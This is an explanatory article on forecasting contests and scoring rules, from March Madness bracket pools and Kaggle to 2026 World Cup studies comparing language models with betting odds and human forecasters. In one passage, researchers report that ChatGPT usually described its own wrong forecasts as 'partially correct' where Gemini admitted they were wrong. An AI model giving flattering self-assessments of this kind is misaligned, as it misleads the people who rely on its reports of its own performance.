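Some pools award extra points for upsets, which changes the best bracket even for someone who only wants to maximize expected points. Kaplan and Garstka studied one run by Erik Packard, a mathematician at Mesa State University, in which correctly picking a No. 12 seed to win in the first round earned 12,285 points, and correctly picking a No. 5 seed earned 5,670. If the No. 12 seed has a 35% chance of beating the No. 5 seed, picking it earns 4,300 points on average, against 3,686 for picking the No. 5 seed, so the upset is the better pick.

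Under these rules, the models outscored picks based on seeds in five of six attempts. The model based on published ratings would have won both years. In 1999 it scored 405,421 points, against the actual winner's 333,572. But the model based on betting odds expected 514,516 points in 1998 and got 213,285, more than two standard deviations lower.

Professional bettors enter many brackets at once. In 2023, the bookmaker DraftKings ran a pool with 12,605 entries at $100 each. The winner received $1 million, and each person could enter up to 100 brackets. Decary and colleagues estimated that their best set of 100 would have had a 2.2% chance of winning the million, almost three times its share of the entries. The set would have cost $10,000, so even a good strategy would lose money in most years.

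### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Contests that ask for probabilities have the same problem if they give prizes only to the top ranks. Under a proper scoring rule, entrants get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but a different forecast may give them a better chance of finishing first.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the other reports 90%. If the first also reports what she believes, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she now has an 80% chance of the prize by her own estimate. Her expected Brier score gets worse, but that doesn't affect the prize.

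Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyzed a more general version, in which forecasters care about both their score and their rank. They showed that such forecasters typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe, so well-calibrated people can appear overconfident. Someone who knows about this incentive can correct for it. Some of the extreme tips in ProbabilityFootball may have been deliberate gambles of this kind, though that probably doesn't explain every final score hundreds of points below zero.

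Contests can also distort forecasts toward caution. The mathematician Niall MacKay recalls in *Who has the best probabilities?* that he was leading his department's 2010 World Cup contest with a few games left. To protect his lead, he entered more cautious probabilities than he believed, and found that they nearly matched the bookmakers'. His closest rival, the head of department, had been copying the bookmakers throughout. MacKay won by 0.002 on the Brier scale, which he attributes to luck.

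Even if everyone is honest, the winner of a large contest may not be one of the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 300 entrants and 100 questions. The entrants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In a two-person contest, the forecaster whose typical error was 5 points smaller won about 75% of the time. With all 300 entrants, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th best forecaster, and the very best never won.

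Suppose a contest consists of 100 coin tosses. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always has a total Brier score of 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, which is worse, but luck typically moves that total by about 1 point either way, so they have about a 16% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. The best forecasters make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same score. If there are many worse forecasters, a few will almost certainly score better because their errors happened to match the results.

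Aldous's paradox depends on some entrants being almost perfect. When entrants' errors ranged from 15 to 45 points instead, better forecasters were more likely to win, though less so than one might expect. The simulated entrants also made independent errors, but real entrants read the same news and tend to be wrong together, which should leave fewer lucky outliers.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their remedy is a lottery. With *n* entrants, each has a chance of winning equal to

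1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the two-way Brier score. In the example with two forecasters, the honest one who says 80% has a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happens and 58.5% if it does not. By her own beliefs, that averages 50.5%. If she says 95%, the average falls to 49.4%, so exaggerating no longer pays.

The lottery encourages honest forecasts but hardly rewards skill, since nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest holding one lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

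However, the lottery can need many games to reliably pick the better forecaster. Suppose one of two forecasters knows the true chances in a series of even games and the other is off by 10 percentage points each time. Giving the prize for the best total score would pick the better forecaster 95% of the time after about 270 games, while the lottery would need about 27,000. The lottery also can't use the logarithmic score, because that score's penalty has no upper limit.

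### Kaggle's yearly contest

Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, has run a contest on the NCAA tournament since 2014. Entrants submit a probability for every possible pairing of teams before the tournament, and Kaggle scores only the games that take place. The contest switched from the logarithmic score to the Brier score in 2023. It now covers the women's tournament too.

The 2017 winner, the statistician Andrew Landgraf, openly aimed for the prize. According to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, he beat more than 440 competitors. Witkowski and colleagues recount that he modeled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. He estimated that submitting the probabilities he believed would give him a 15% chance of finishing in the top five, and his two optimized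 entries would give him 25%.

A contestant who finished 79th of 341 teams in 2015 said in a talk at the useR! 2015 conference that most of the top teams, and most of the bottom ones, had adjusted their forecasts for a few games by hand. The winner's logarithmic score was 0.439 and the median was 0.489 (lower is better). Raising a forecast from 50% to 95% in one game improves the average over 63 games by 0.010 if the team wins and worsens it by 0.037 if it loses. Such gambles worsen the expected score, but three or four lucky ones could lift a middling entry close to the top.

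LaRock (2026), in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, adopted the opposite policy. He came 21st of 3,485 in 2026 with an average Brier score of 0.1204 (0.1417 for the men's tournament and 0.0991 for the women's). His instinct as a former player and coach had been to lower the probabilities of strong favorites, from 93% for instance, to allow for upsets, but he calculated that any such change makes the expected score worse. That is true if the model's 93% is correct, because the Brier score is proper. If the model is overconfident, moving the forecast towards 50% would help. A contestant trying to finish first may also do better by changing the forecasts, because the calculation applies only to the expected score.

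Rankings from a single year depend heavily on luck. Michael Lopez and Gregory Matthews won the first contest in 2014 and then simulated it many times to find out how lucky they had been. Inside Science's *How Do You Win A March Madness Bracket?* (2015) reports that even under the assumptions most favorable to their model, they had only about a 12% chance of winning and less than a 50% chance of finishing in the top ten. In *Model Deep Dive*, another entrant reports that much the same model finished 2nd of 707 in 2021, 430th of 930 in 2022 and 737th of 1,033 in 2023. The change in scoring rule may have contributed to the 2023 result, since the entrant did not recalibrate the model, but it can't explain the fall in 2022.

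### Chatbots and 200 million brackets

In 2025, the news site Axios also entered several chatbots in its readers' women's tournament pool, which had 46 completed brackets. Axios' *AI still needs to up its March Madness game* (2025) reports that Anthropic's entry finished 24th and OpenAI's ChatGPT 30th. An entry from 4C Predictions, a company that sells AI sports forecasts, finished 18th, and the journalist who ran the pool finished 32nd.

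These ranks are very weak evidence of forecasting ability. ChatGPT picked South Carolina as champion and would have finished much higher if South Carolina had beaten Connecticut in the final. The bracket also doesn't record how confident ChatGPT was in South Carolina.

The company's chief executive pointed to its men's bracket, which correctly named all four semifinalists. All four were No. 1 seeds, so anyone who followed the seeds would have named them too. The bracket also correctly predicted Houston's upset of Duke, but one correct upset pick is weak evidence of skill, for the reasons McCrea and Hirt give.

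Chatbots had trouble reading the bracket in 2025 but had largely overcome this by 2026. In Axios' *AI is ready to help you fill out your March Madness bracket*, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all produced complete brackets when told to search the web and check for injuries. Each included a few upsets and gave reasons for them, though Gemini needed one correction to its semifinal pairings. All three picked Connecticut to win the women's title, and ChatGPT and Claude both picked Duke for the men's. Entries that pick the same champion tend to score well or badly together, so three chatbots in one pool provide less evidence than three independent forecasters would.

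In a much larger experiment at the University of Illinois, Fagen-Ulmschneider and Hyde (2026), in *Exploring The Best NCAA March Madness Brackets*, used BracketOdds, a statistical model developed by the computer scientist Sheldon Jacobson and colleagues, to generate 200,995,836 different brackets before the 2026 men's tournament. To compare them fairly with ESPN's contest, they used the first 26,567,887, the number of brackets people had entered there. The best of these scored 1,840 points, against 1,810 for the best ESPN entry.

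The winning bracket got 57 of the 63 games right. It lost only 80 points on its six mistakes, so four must have been in the first round and two in the second, and it got every later game right. The best of all 201 million brackets scored 1,850. Fagen-Ulmschneider and Hyde report that in the women's tournament, the best of about 201 million brackets scored 1,900, 30 points more than the best bracket at ESPN.

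The score of the best bracket in a huge set depends on how varied the brackets are as well as how good the forecasts are. Brill, Wyner and Barnett (2023) showed this in *Entropy-Based Strategies for Multi-Bracket Pools*, using a simplified tournament in which the favorite wins each game with a known probability. For a single entry, picking every favorite gives the highest expected score. The more entries there are, the more random the picks should be to maximize the best entry's expected score, until with very many entries they contain about as many upsets as the real tournament.

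BracketOdds deliberately varied its brackets. Millions of ESPN entrants picked the same few champions, so their brackets covered fewer of the possible results. The best BracketOdds bracket could therefore outscore the best ESPN bracket even if the average ESPN entrant predicted games just as well. Nobody could have picked out the 1,840-point bracket from the other 26 million beforehand.

Fagen-Ulmschneider and Hyde did choose three brackets in advance and entered them at ESPN. The model had produced each one three separate times, so they were probably among its most likely brackets. One scored 1,620 points and ranked 12,744th, ahead of 99.95% of entries, while the other two did worse. Choosing in advance makes this a better test than the 1,840 points. But all three brackets were scored on the same 63 games, and any model's most likely brackets will score well in a year when the favorites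 do well.

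## Language models forecasting soccer matches

Several research teams independently tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the 2026 World Cup in June and July. They collected forecasts before kickoff, and fans and bookmakers were forecasting the same 104 matches. A test on past matches may measure a model's memory rather than its forecasting, because its training text may include the results, but these matches took place after the models were trained.

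The tournament had 72 group matches, which could end in a draw, and 32 knockout matches, which went to extra time and then penalties if the score was level after 90 minutes. The Brier scores below are three-way, so a forecast of one third for each result gets 0.667.

### Four chatbots and a bookmaker

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) used four chatbots through their consumer interfaces. About 24 hours before each match, each chatbot searched the web, gave its three probabilities and placed a virtual bet of up to $100. The researchers calculated the market forecast by removing the margin from bookmakers' published odds.

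| Forecaster | Correct picks | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error of top pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 0.116 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 0.097 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 0.068 |

The market had a better Brier score than every model, but the best two models were only 0.002 behind and had slightly better logarithmic scores. The result is therefore closer to a tie than to a win for the market.

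The four chatbots made the same top pick in 92% of matches. In each of the other eight matches, one chatbot disagreed with the other three, and the market odds for the two teams were nearly equal. The chatbots' probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast and ChatGPT in 92%, so these two were at least partly repeating the market. Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts, but its probabilities were still close to the market's. It may have read the odds without saying so, or reached similar probabilities from news and results.

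All four chatbots looked underconfident about their top picks. The last column of the table gives the average gap between stated and observed frequencies within bins of forecasts. With 104 matches in about six bins, luck alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an average gap of about 0.09, so these figures are weak evidence of miscalibration. The market also looked underconfident, since teams it priced near 62% won 78% of the time. The chatbots made almost identical picks, so they would all look too cautious in a tournament where favorites did well, just as most Monash entrants looked too cautious in 2011.

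After each match, Ding and colleagues told the chatbots the score and asked them to judge their own forecasts. When its top pick had been wrong, Gemini called its forecast incorrect 86% of the time. ChatGPT did so only 36% of the time, usually choosing "partially correct" instead. The researchers treat this as a measure of honesty, which seems harsh because a forecast of 50% for the favorite and 27% for a draw is not bad just because the match is drawn.

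### What web access adds

Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, ran a more controlled experiment with seven models, using programming interfaces rather than consumer apps. Each model forecast every match under 12 conditions: with or without web search, at three times, and with two versions of the prompt, for a total of 8,736 forecasts. The prompt gave the teams, stage, venue and kickoff time, but no statistics or odds.

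Web access had the clearest effect. A day before kickoff, it improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512, a gain of 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.040). Models with the search tool used it in 84.5% of cases, and the least active model used it in fewer than half. Web access cost an average of 11 cents more per forecast.

Closing odds scored 0.498, an improvement of 0.169 over giving every result a probability of one third. Language models without web access, which had no news from the tournament, achieved 78% of that improvement, and models with web access achieved 92%. The odds on national teams therefore reflect mostly old information, such as which countries have strong squads.

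Part of the gain from web access may come from finding the betting odds. Web access raised the share of the models' explanations that mentioned betting markets by 60 percentage points, and the models also mentioned recent form and injuries much more often. The experiment cannot separate the effect of reading the odds from that of reading the news behind them. Forecasting two hours before kickoff instead of a day before improved the score by only 0.002.

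In *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), all three models tested had better overall scores without search than with it. This seems to contradict Schröder and colleagues' result, but the *WorldCupArena* models without search received a prepared package of squads, form, statistics, news and available odds, while those in Schröder and colleagues' experiment received almost nothing. Search helps a model that lacks current information, but it may not help one that has already been given it.

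Schröder and colleagues compared the forecasts made two hours before kickoff, with web access, with closing odds.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.497 | 63.5% |
| Closing odds | 0.498 | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.506 | 63.5% |
| Average of the seven models | 0.507 | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.511 | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.517 | 61.5% |
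| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.518 | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.529 | 60.1% |

Gemini's lead of 0.001 over the odds has a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.008, so it shows only that the two were about equally good. Mistral picked the most winners but had the second-worst Brier score, because its probabilities were less accurate than its picks. Schröder and colleagues separately compared all 21 pairs of models on forecasts made a day ahead and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

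### One tournament, several market scores

The market scored 0.469 in one paper and 0.498 in the other, on the same 104 matches. The models that both papers tested also scored higher in the latter.

| Forecaster | Ding and colleagues | Schröder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.469 | 0.498 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.517 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 0.497 |

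Ding and colleagues took their odds, mostly one bookmaker's, from published match previews, and used opening odds for the knockout matches. Schröder and colleagues used the median of 15 to 25 bookmakers' odds just before kickoff. Closing odds are normally the better forecast, so Schröder and colleagues' market score should have benefited, but it was worse. Luck in one tournament could reverse the usual order, but it would not obviously make the models look worse as well.

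Any difference in how the researchers recorded match results would affect every forecaster's score. Bookmakers settle an ordinary bet on the score after 90 minutes, so a knockout match that is level at that point counts as a draw even if one team wins in extra time. Both papers say they use 90-minute results, but their draw counts differ. Schröder and colleagues report a draw rate of 27.9%, which implies 29 draws. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) counted 27, 20 in the group stage and 7 in the knockout stage, in *WorldCup Arena*, a separate project with almost the same name as the one above.

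Ding and colleagues appear to have counted fewer knockout matches as draws. They list eight matches that all four chatbots got wrong. These must be knockout matches, because the chatbots were all wrong about at least 18 group matches. Four of the eight went to penalties, and the favorite lost the other four. A forecaster who picks a team is wrong whenever a match counts as a draw, so the paper's knockout results can hardly include more than four or five draws. Most likely, some matches decided in extra time were recorded as wins.

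Recording a win instead of a draw lowers the three-way Brier score by

2(*p*₁ − *p*₂),

where *p*₁ is the probability given to the winner and *p*₂ the probability given to a draw. For a favorite at 50% and a draw at 27%, that is 0.46, or 0.0044 when spread over 104 matches. Three such matches would account for 0.013 of the 0.029 gap between the market scores, and five would account for 0.022. The odds, or other differences between the two sets of results, would have to explain the rest.

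The share of matches that the market's favorite won also varies between the papers.

| Study | Source of the favorite | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | Closing odds, median of many bookmakers | 63.5% |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | A bookmaker's handicap line | 64.4% |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | Polymarket, last price in the day before kickoff | 65.4% |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | The bookmaker BetVictor | 68.3% |
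| Ding and colleagues | Opening odds, mostly one bookmaker | 68.3% |

A model's score in one paper is therefore hard to compare with a market score in another. Claude trailed the market in both papers, even though Claude Opus 4.8's score of 0.471 in the first looks much better than the closing odds' 0.498 in the second. Gemini was the worst of the four chatbots in one paper and the best of the seven models in the other. The two teams also accessed the models differently, so even models with the same name may not have been identical.

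Extra-time wins may also explain part of the underconfidence that Ding and colleagues found, because counting them as 90-minute wins makes favorites seem to win more often. Schröder and colleagues found no consistent bias when they compared the models' average probabilities with the results.

### Why averaging the models gained so little

Averaging usually helps human forecasters, and the gain equals the spread of the forecasts around their average, by the identity derived for ProbabilityFootball. When Schröder and colleagues averaged their seven models' probabilities, the average had a Brier score only 0.0047 better than a typical model's. The gain was small because the models gave nearly the same forecasts. The correlation between two models' probabilities for the same matches under the same conditions averaged 0.943.

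The two numbers fit together. Suppose *n* models have the same average forecasts, their probabilities have standard deviation *s* over all matches and results, and each pair has correlation *r*. With three possible results, the expected gain from averaging is

3*s*²(1 − *r*)(*n* − 1)/*n*.

With *n* = 7, *r* = 0.943 and *s* = 0.18, the formula gives a gain of 0.0047. The value of *s* was chosen to make the formula match, but it is plausible for soccer probabilities, which range from a few percent to over 80%. If the correlation were 0.5 and the other values stayed the same, the gain would be 0.042, about nine times as large.

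ProbabilityFootball's entrants disagreed far more than the models, and in 2004 averaging the entrants' tips gained roughly 0.08 a game on the scale used here. A typical model is much better than a typical entrant. It already has much of the improvement that averaging gives a human crowd, so averaging models can add less.

Wang, Bian and colleagues found the same thing when they asked six models to pick the result of every match rather than give probabilities. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. On average, they were right 63.9% of the time. A majority vote was right 65.4% of the time, and Claude, the best single model, was right 66.3% of the time. The prompts included a bookmaker's handicap line, and each model picked the bookmaker's favorite in 86% to 90% of matches.

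A vote among models cannot correct an error they all make. The market gave Spain an 89% chance of beating Cape Verde, and all 13 systems tested by Wang, Gui and colleagues predicted a Spanish win by 3–0 or 4–0, but the match ended 0–0. All 13 also picked France to win the third-place match, which England won 6–4. Before the tournament, Schröder and colleagues asked their seven models to predict each group's winner under four conditions. All 28 answers for Group K were Portugal, but Colombia won the group.

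Some of this agreement is good forecasting, since Spain was the right pick against Cape Verde. The models' probabilities matter more than whether they got these matches wrong. If the true chance is 89%, forecasters are right to all say 89%.

Wang, Bian and colleagues also criticize the models for predicting a draw in only 8 to 14 of the matches, when 27 were level after 90 minutes. But a model that maximizes accuracy should hardly ever predict a draw, for the same reason that Oddsportal's tipsters seldom did. The models show a clearer bias toward 2–1 scores, which they predicted in 28% of matches, nearly twice as often as players of the online game Superbru did.

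### Giving one model several roles

When models agree too much, one remedy is to have them look at different information. Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) tried this in *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, using Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in every role. One agent studied statistics, another looked for news about injuries, tactics and press conferences, a critic reviewed their forecasts, and a final agent combined everything. The researchers told the agents not to look at odds but had no technical means of stopping them. The system forecast the last 56 matches about 20 hours before kickoff.

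Each forecast consisted of three exact scores, each with a probability. The main measure multiplies each probability by the points its score would earn in a prediction game run by UEFA, European soccer's governing body, and adds the three products.

| Forecaster | Main measure (higher is better) | Actual score among the three | First choice exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agent | 1.066 | 23 of 56 | 7 of 56 |
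| Betting market | 1.033 | 23 of 56 | 11 of 56 |
| Final agent | 1.030 | 18 of 56 | 5 of 56 |
| Statistics agent | 1.009 | 20 of 56 | 7 of 56 |
| Typical soccer scores | 0.607 | 14 of 56 | 8 of 56 |

The news agent's lead over the market is doubtful because the measure is not a proper scoring rule. It rises in direct proportion to the probabilities, so a forecaster gains by putting more probability on its three listed scorelines, whether or not that is justified. The news agent gave its three scorelines a total probability of 38.6% on average, compared with 35.9% for the market. Dividing each forecaster's result by its total gives 2.76 for the news agent and 2.88 for the market, which puts the market ahead.

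The final agent did no better than the best specialist because the two specialists' forecasts were so similar. They shared at least two of their three scores in 50 of the 56 matches, and the final agent never gave more than one score that neither specialist had listed. Giving one model different instructions did not make its forecasts very different, at least on matches where the statistics and the news usually favored the same team.

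### Letting different models talk

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, let three small, cheap models from different companies discuss their forecasts: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In their World Cup study, each model first forecast the winners of the 12 groups and the 32 knockout matches on its own. Groups of three then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a team and a probability. The researchers also recorded Polymarket's price at the time for each of the 44 events.

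The forecasts the models agreed on had a lower Brier score than the average of their independent forecasts. In the researchers' studies of other tasks, copies of a single model gained nothing from talking to each other, which would fit the four-role system's failure to improve on its best specialist. But the researchers did not test copies on soccer.

The gain on soccer rests on only 44 results, no matter how many groups discussed each match. Averaged forecasts tend to be underconfident, while a group that agrees on a favorite may settle on a higher probability. That would improve its scores in a tournament where favorites did well, but worsen them if there were many upsets. Small models may also gain more from discussion than larger models that already forecast about as well as the betting odds.

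### Which model is best?

Wang, Bian and colleagues scored six models on their World Cup forecasts. The models answered seven questions about each match, such as the result, the exact score and whether both teams would score, and a few about the whole tournament. Claude Opus 4.8 finished first with 897 points and GLM-5.2 last with 813. When the researchers resampled the matches 10,000 times, Claude came first in 54% of the samples. They also scored the same answers in five ways, and three different models came first.

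Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, asked each of ten chatbots for one forecast of the entire tournament before it began. Like a bracket pool, this format rewards forecasters whose teams keep winning. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the only chatbot to pick Spain as champion, finished first with 744 points. Total points had a correlation of 0.99 with points from the knockout stage and 0.06 with points from group matches. Perplexity Pro tied for the best score on the group matches but got no points from the knockout stage and finished ninth.

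The ten chatbots correctly predicted between 42 and 46 of the 72 group match results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 46, as many as the bookmaker's favorites in Wang, Bian and colleagues' data, although it had to forecast every match before the tournament started. Group matches are the safest to compare between papers because they never go to extra time. But the best and worst chatbots were only four matches apart, and luck typically changes one forecaster's total by about that much.

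Wang, Gui and colleagues compared 13 systems with the most common pick in a group of soccer fans, which was right 69.7% of the time. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7 with web search, was right 70.7% of the time, a difference of about one match. The fans could enter their picks until kickoff, while the systems had to answer 24 hours ahead, and the forecasters did not all cover the same matches.

### Betting on the forecasts

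Models with similar accuracy could get different betting results, because a bettor has to decide when the odds are wrong and how much to stake. Ding and colleagues reported large differences between the four chatbots they tested.

| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
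| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| $100 on every favorite | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

Claude bet against the market's favorite 58% of the time and lost 24% on those bets. Grok did so only five times, for a 33% return. The researchers conclude that betting against the market loses money for every chatbot, but five bets are too few to show whether it does for Grok.

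Luck could explain much of the variation in the table. Chance typically moves the return by 8 percentage points over about 100 equal bets on favorites, and by about 15 over 73 bets at longer odds, like Claude's. Even the 28-point gap between Grok and Claude is less than two standard errors, and unequal stakes increase the uncertainty.

The returns on favorites may also be too high. If the results count extra-time wins as 90-minute wins, the simulation paid out on bets that a real bookmaker would have settled as losses. At even money, each such match turns a $100 loss on the favorite into a $100 gain, so correcting a few of them would remove much of the $1,041 profit.

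KellyBench is a longer test in which models bet throughout a simulated Premier League season. Every model lost money on average. The odds include a margin of about 5%, so a model has to forecast noticeably better than the bookmaker to break even.

The losses can be much worse than 5% for a bettor who is overconfident. Suppose a team's true chance is 50% and the odds are 1.90, which is even money less the margin. A model that wrongly thinks the chance is 58% sees a profitable bet, and the Kelly rule tells it to stake

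(0.58 × 1.90 − 1)/(1.90 − 1) = 11%

of its bank. Its bank will then shrink by about 1.1% per bet in the long run, and after 100 such bets the typical bank will have lost about two thirds of its value. A model with perfectly calibrated probabilities would not bet at all. The profit from a single season depends heavily on luck, so it is useful that KellyBench also assesses the models with an expert rubric instead of relying on profit alone.

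### League seasons and newer models

All these World Cup results come from models that companies had released by early summer 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones. Schröder and colleagues also tried a newer model, Claude Fable 5, during the tournament, but left it out of their comparisons because it was unavailable for part of the time and returned only 580 of 1,248 forecasts.

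They planned to continue with the 2026–27 seasons of the Spanish, English and German top divisions, which began in August. The three leagues play 1,066 matches a season, ten times as many as the World Cup, and their regular matches have no extra time to complicate the results. Bookmakers also set odds on them every week, which makes them a harder test than matches between national teams that rarely play each other.

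Even a full season may not show whether the best models can beat the odds. Over 104 matches, Gemini's lead over the closing odds was 0.001, with an uncertainty of about 0.007 in either direction. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of matches, so reducing it to the size of the lead would take about 5,000 matches, or nearly five seasons of all three leagues.

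## Choosing a human baseline for AI forecasters

At the 2026 World Cup, the best language models forecast about as well as the closing odds, which is a strong result because few forecasters of any kind match the odds. Beating most fans would have been a much weaker result, since a plain average of the fans' own tips usually does that too. A claim that an AI system forecasts "better than humans" therefore means little without knowing which humans it was compared with.

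### Five baselines

| Baseline | Example | What a better score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | A 58% chance for every NFL home team | The system can tell strong teams from weak ones |
| Typical amateur | The median entrant in a contest | It avoids common mistakes, chiefly overconfidence |
| Crowd average | The mean of all entrants' tips | It forecasts better than the fans do together |
| Best individuals | People with the best records so far | It forecasts better than skilled people working alone |
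| Closing odds | Bookmakers' last prices, without the margin | It has information or judgment that the betting market lacks |

The table lists the baselines roughly from easiest to hardest to beat, but the order of the first two depends on the contest. The median ProbabilityFootball entrant scored worse than if they had given every team a 50% chance, so a forecaster could beat that entrant without knowing anything about the NFL. Most regular Monash entrants, however, beat a constant 50% forecast.

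The share of people a system beats is a poor summary of its skill. In the 2003 ProbabilityFootball contest, the simple average of the entrants' forecasts ranked 39th against 1,947 entrants. An AI system that finished between 40th and 97th would have beaten at least 95% of the entrants but been less accurate than that average, which anyone could calculate in a spreadsheet.

The best individual forecasters are a sound baseline only if testers choose them beforehand, because luck helps decide who wins a large contest. Likewise, if testers run fifty models and report the best one, they have selected it partly for luck, which gives its score an advantage over that of a human panel chosen in advance.

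Closing odds are the hardest baseline in the major sports, but they reflect the statistical models that bettors and bookmakers use as well as human judgment. A system that beats the odds has therefore beaten people and their computers together, and one that loses may still forecast better than any unaided person.

### What a perfect forecaster would score

A Brier score also depends on which games are forecast. *Predictability in Major League Sports* (2026) compares three forecasts for the 2009 to 2025 seasons of the four big American leagues. The first gives every home team the same chance of winning, based on how often home teams have won so far that season. The second is the Bradley–Terry model, which rates each team from its results that season. The third is the average of several bookmakers' odds. The two-way Brier scores below cover the second half of each season, so the model had earlier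 results to use.

| League | Games | Home-team rule | Bradley–Terry model | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 19,301 | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.239 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 9,478 | 0.248 | 0.245 | 0.236 |
| NFL | 2,124 | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.203 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 9,695 | 0.245 | 0.218 | 0.199 |

The bookmakers' odds scored best in every league, but their improvement on the home-team rule was 0.046 in the NBA and only 0.010 in baseball. A simple rating model scored better in the NBA than the bookmakers did in baseball, but that comparison doesn't show which is the better forecaster. The same model hardly improved on the home-team rule in the NFL, probably because a team plays only 16 or 17 games a season and half a season is too few games to rate it.

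For someone who knows that a team's true chance is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) = 0.25 − (*q* − 0.5)²,

so even games have the worst floor. If the odds are right, baseball's 0.239 corresponds to a typical favorite with about a 60% chance, and the NBA's 0.199 to one with about 73%.

The best expected score also varies between seasons of the same league. Matter of Stats simulated seasons of Australian football, treating the bookmakers' probabilities as the true chances. A tipster who knew those chances averaged a Brier score of 0.210 in seasons like 2007, which had many games between even teams, and 0.168 in seasons like 2013, which had many strong favorites. On the Monash scale, where higher is better, the same tipster earned 0.127 bits a game in seasons like 2007 and 0.271 in seasons like 2013.

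A tipster's errors raise the expected score above the floor by roughly the square of the typical error, so a typical error of 10 percentage points adds about 0.01. An average score of 0.20 would mean a typical error of about 18 points in a season like 2013, but in a season like 2007 it would be better than a perfect tipster's expected score. That much luck is quite possible, since luck typically moves a perfect tipster's average by 0.013 in either direction over 200 games in which the favorite has a 70% chance of winning.

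A human score from one season is therefore a bad baseline for an AI score from another. When humans and the AI must forecast different games, a better comparison is how much of the gap between the naive rule's score and the odds' score each one closes. The Bradley–Terry model closes 59% of that gap in the NBA, about 40% in baseball and 9% in the NFL.

### The human side of general benchmarks

Sports researchers can use existing contests and odds as a human baseline, but researchers who build benchmarks on politics, economics and technology often have to recruit human forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark made up only of questions that nobody can answer yet. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Software writes the other half from public datasets. One such question might be whether a country will have more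 protests next month than this month.

In July 2024, two groups of people forecast 200 of the questions. One group consisted of 500 members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and through Facebook advertisements. Each person spent an hour on 20 questions, which produced about 49 forecasts a question. The other group consisted of 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record on geopolitical questions. They had nine days, and halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The group made an average of eight forecasts a question.

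In ForecastBench, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public's had 0.121. The best language model at the time scored 0.122, but it was given the market's forecast for every market question. The best model without those forecasts scored 0.136.

Both human baselines are crowd medians, so neither describes a typical person. A reader commenting on *How well can large language models predict the future*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, objected that this compares one model with many people. The comparison is reasonable for deciding which forecast to use, since anyone can take a median, but unfair for judging whether a model reasons better than a person.

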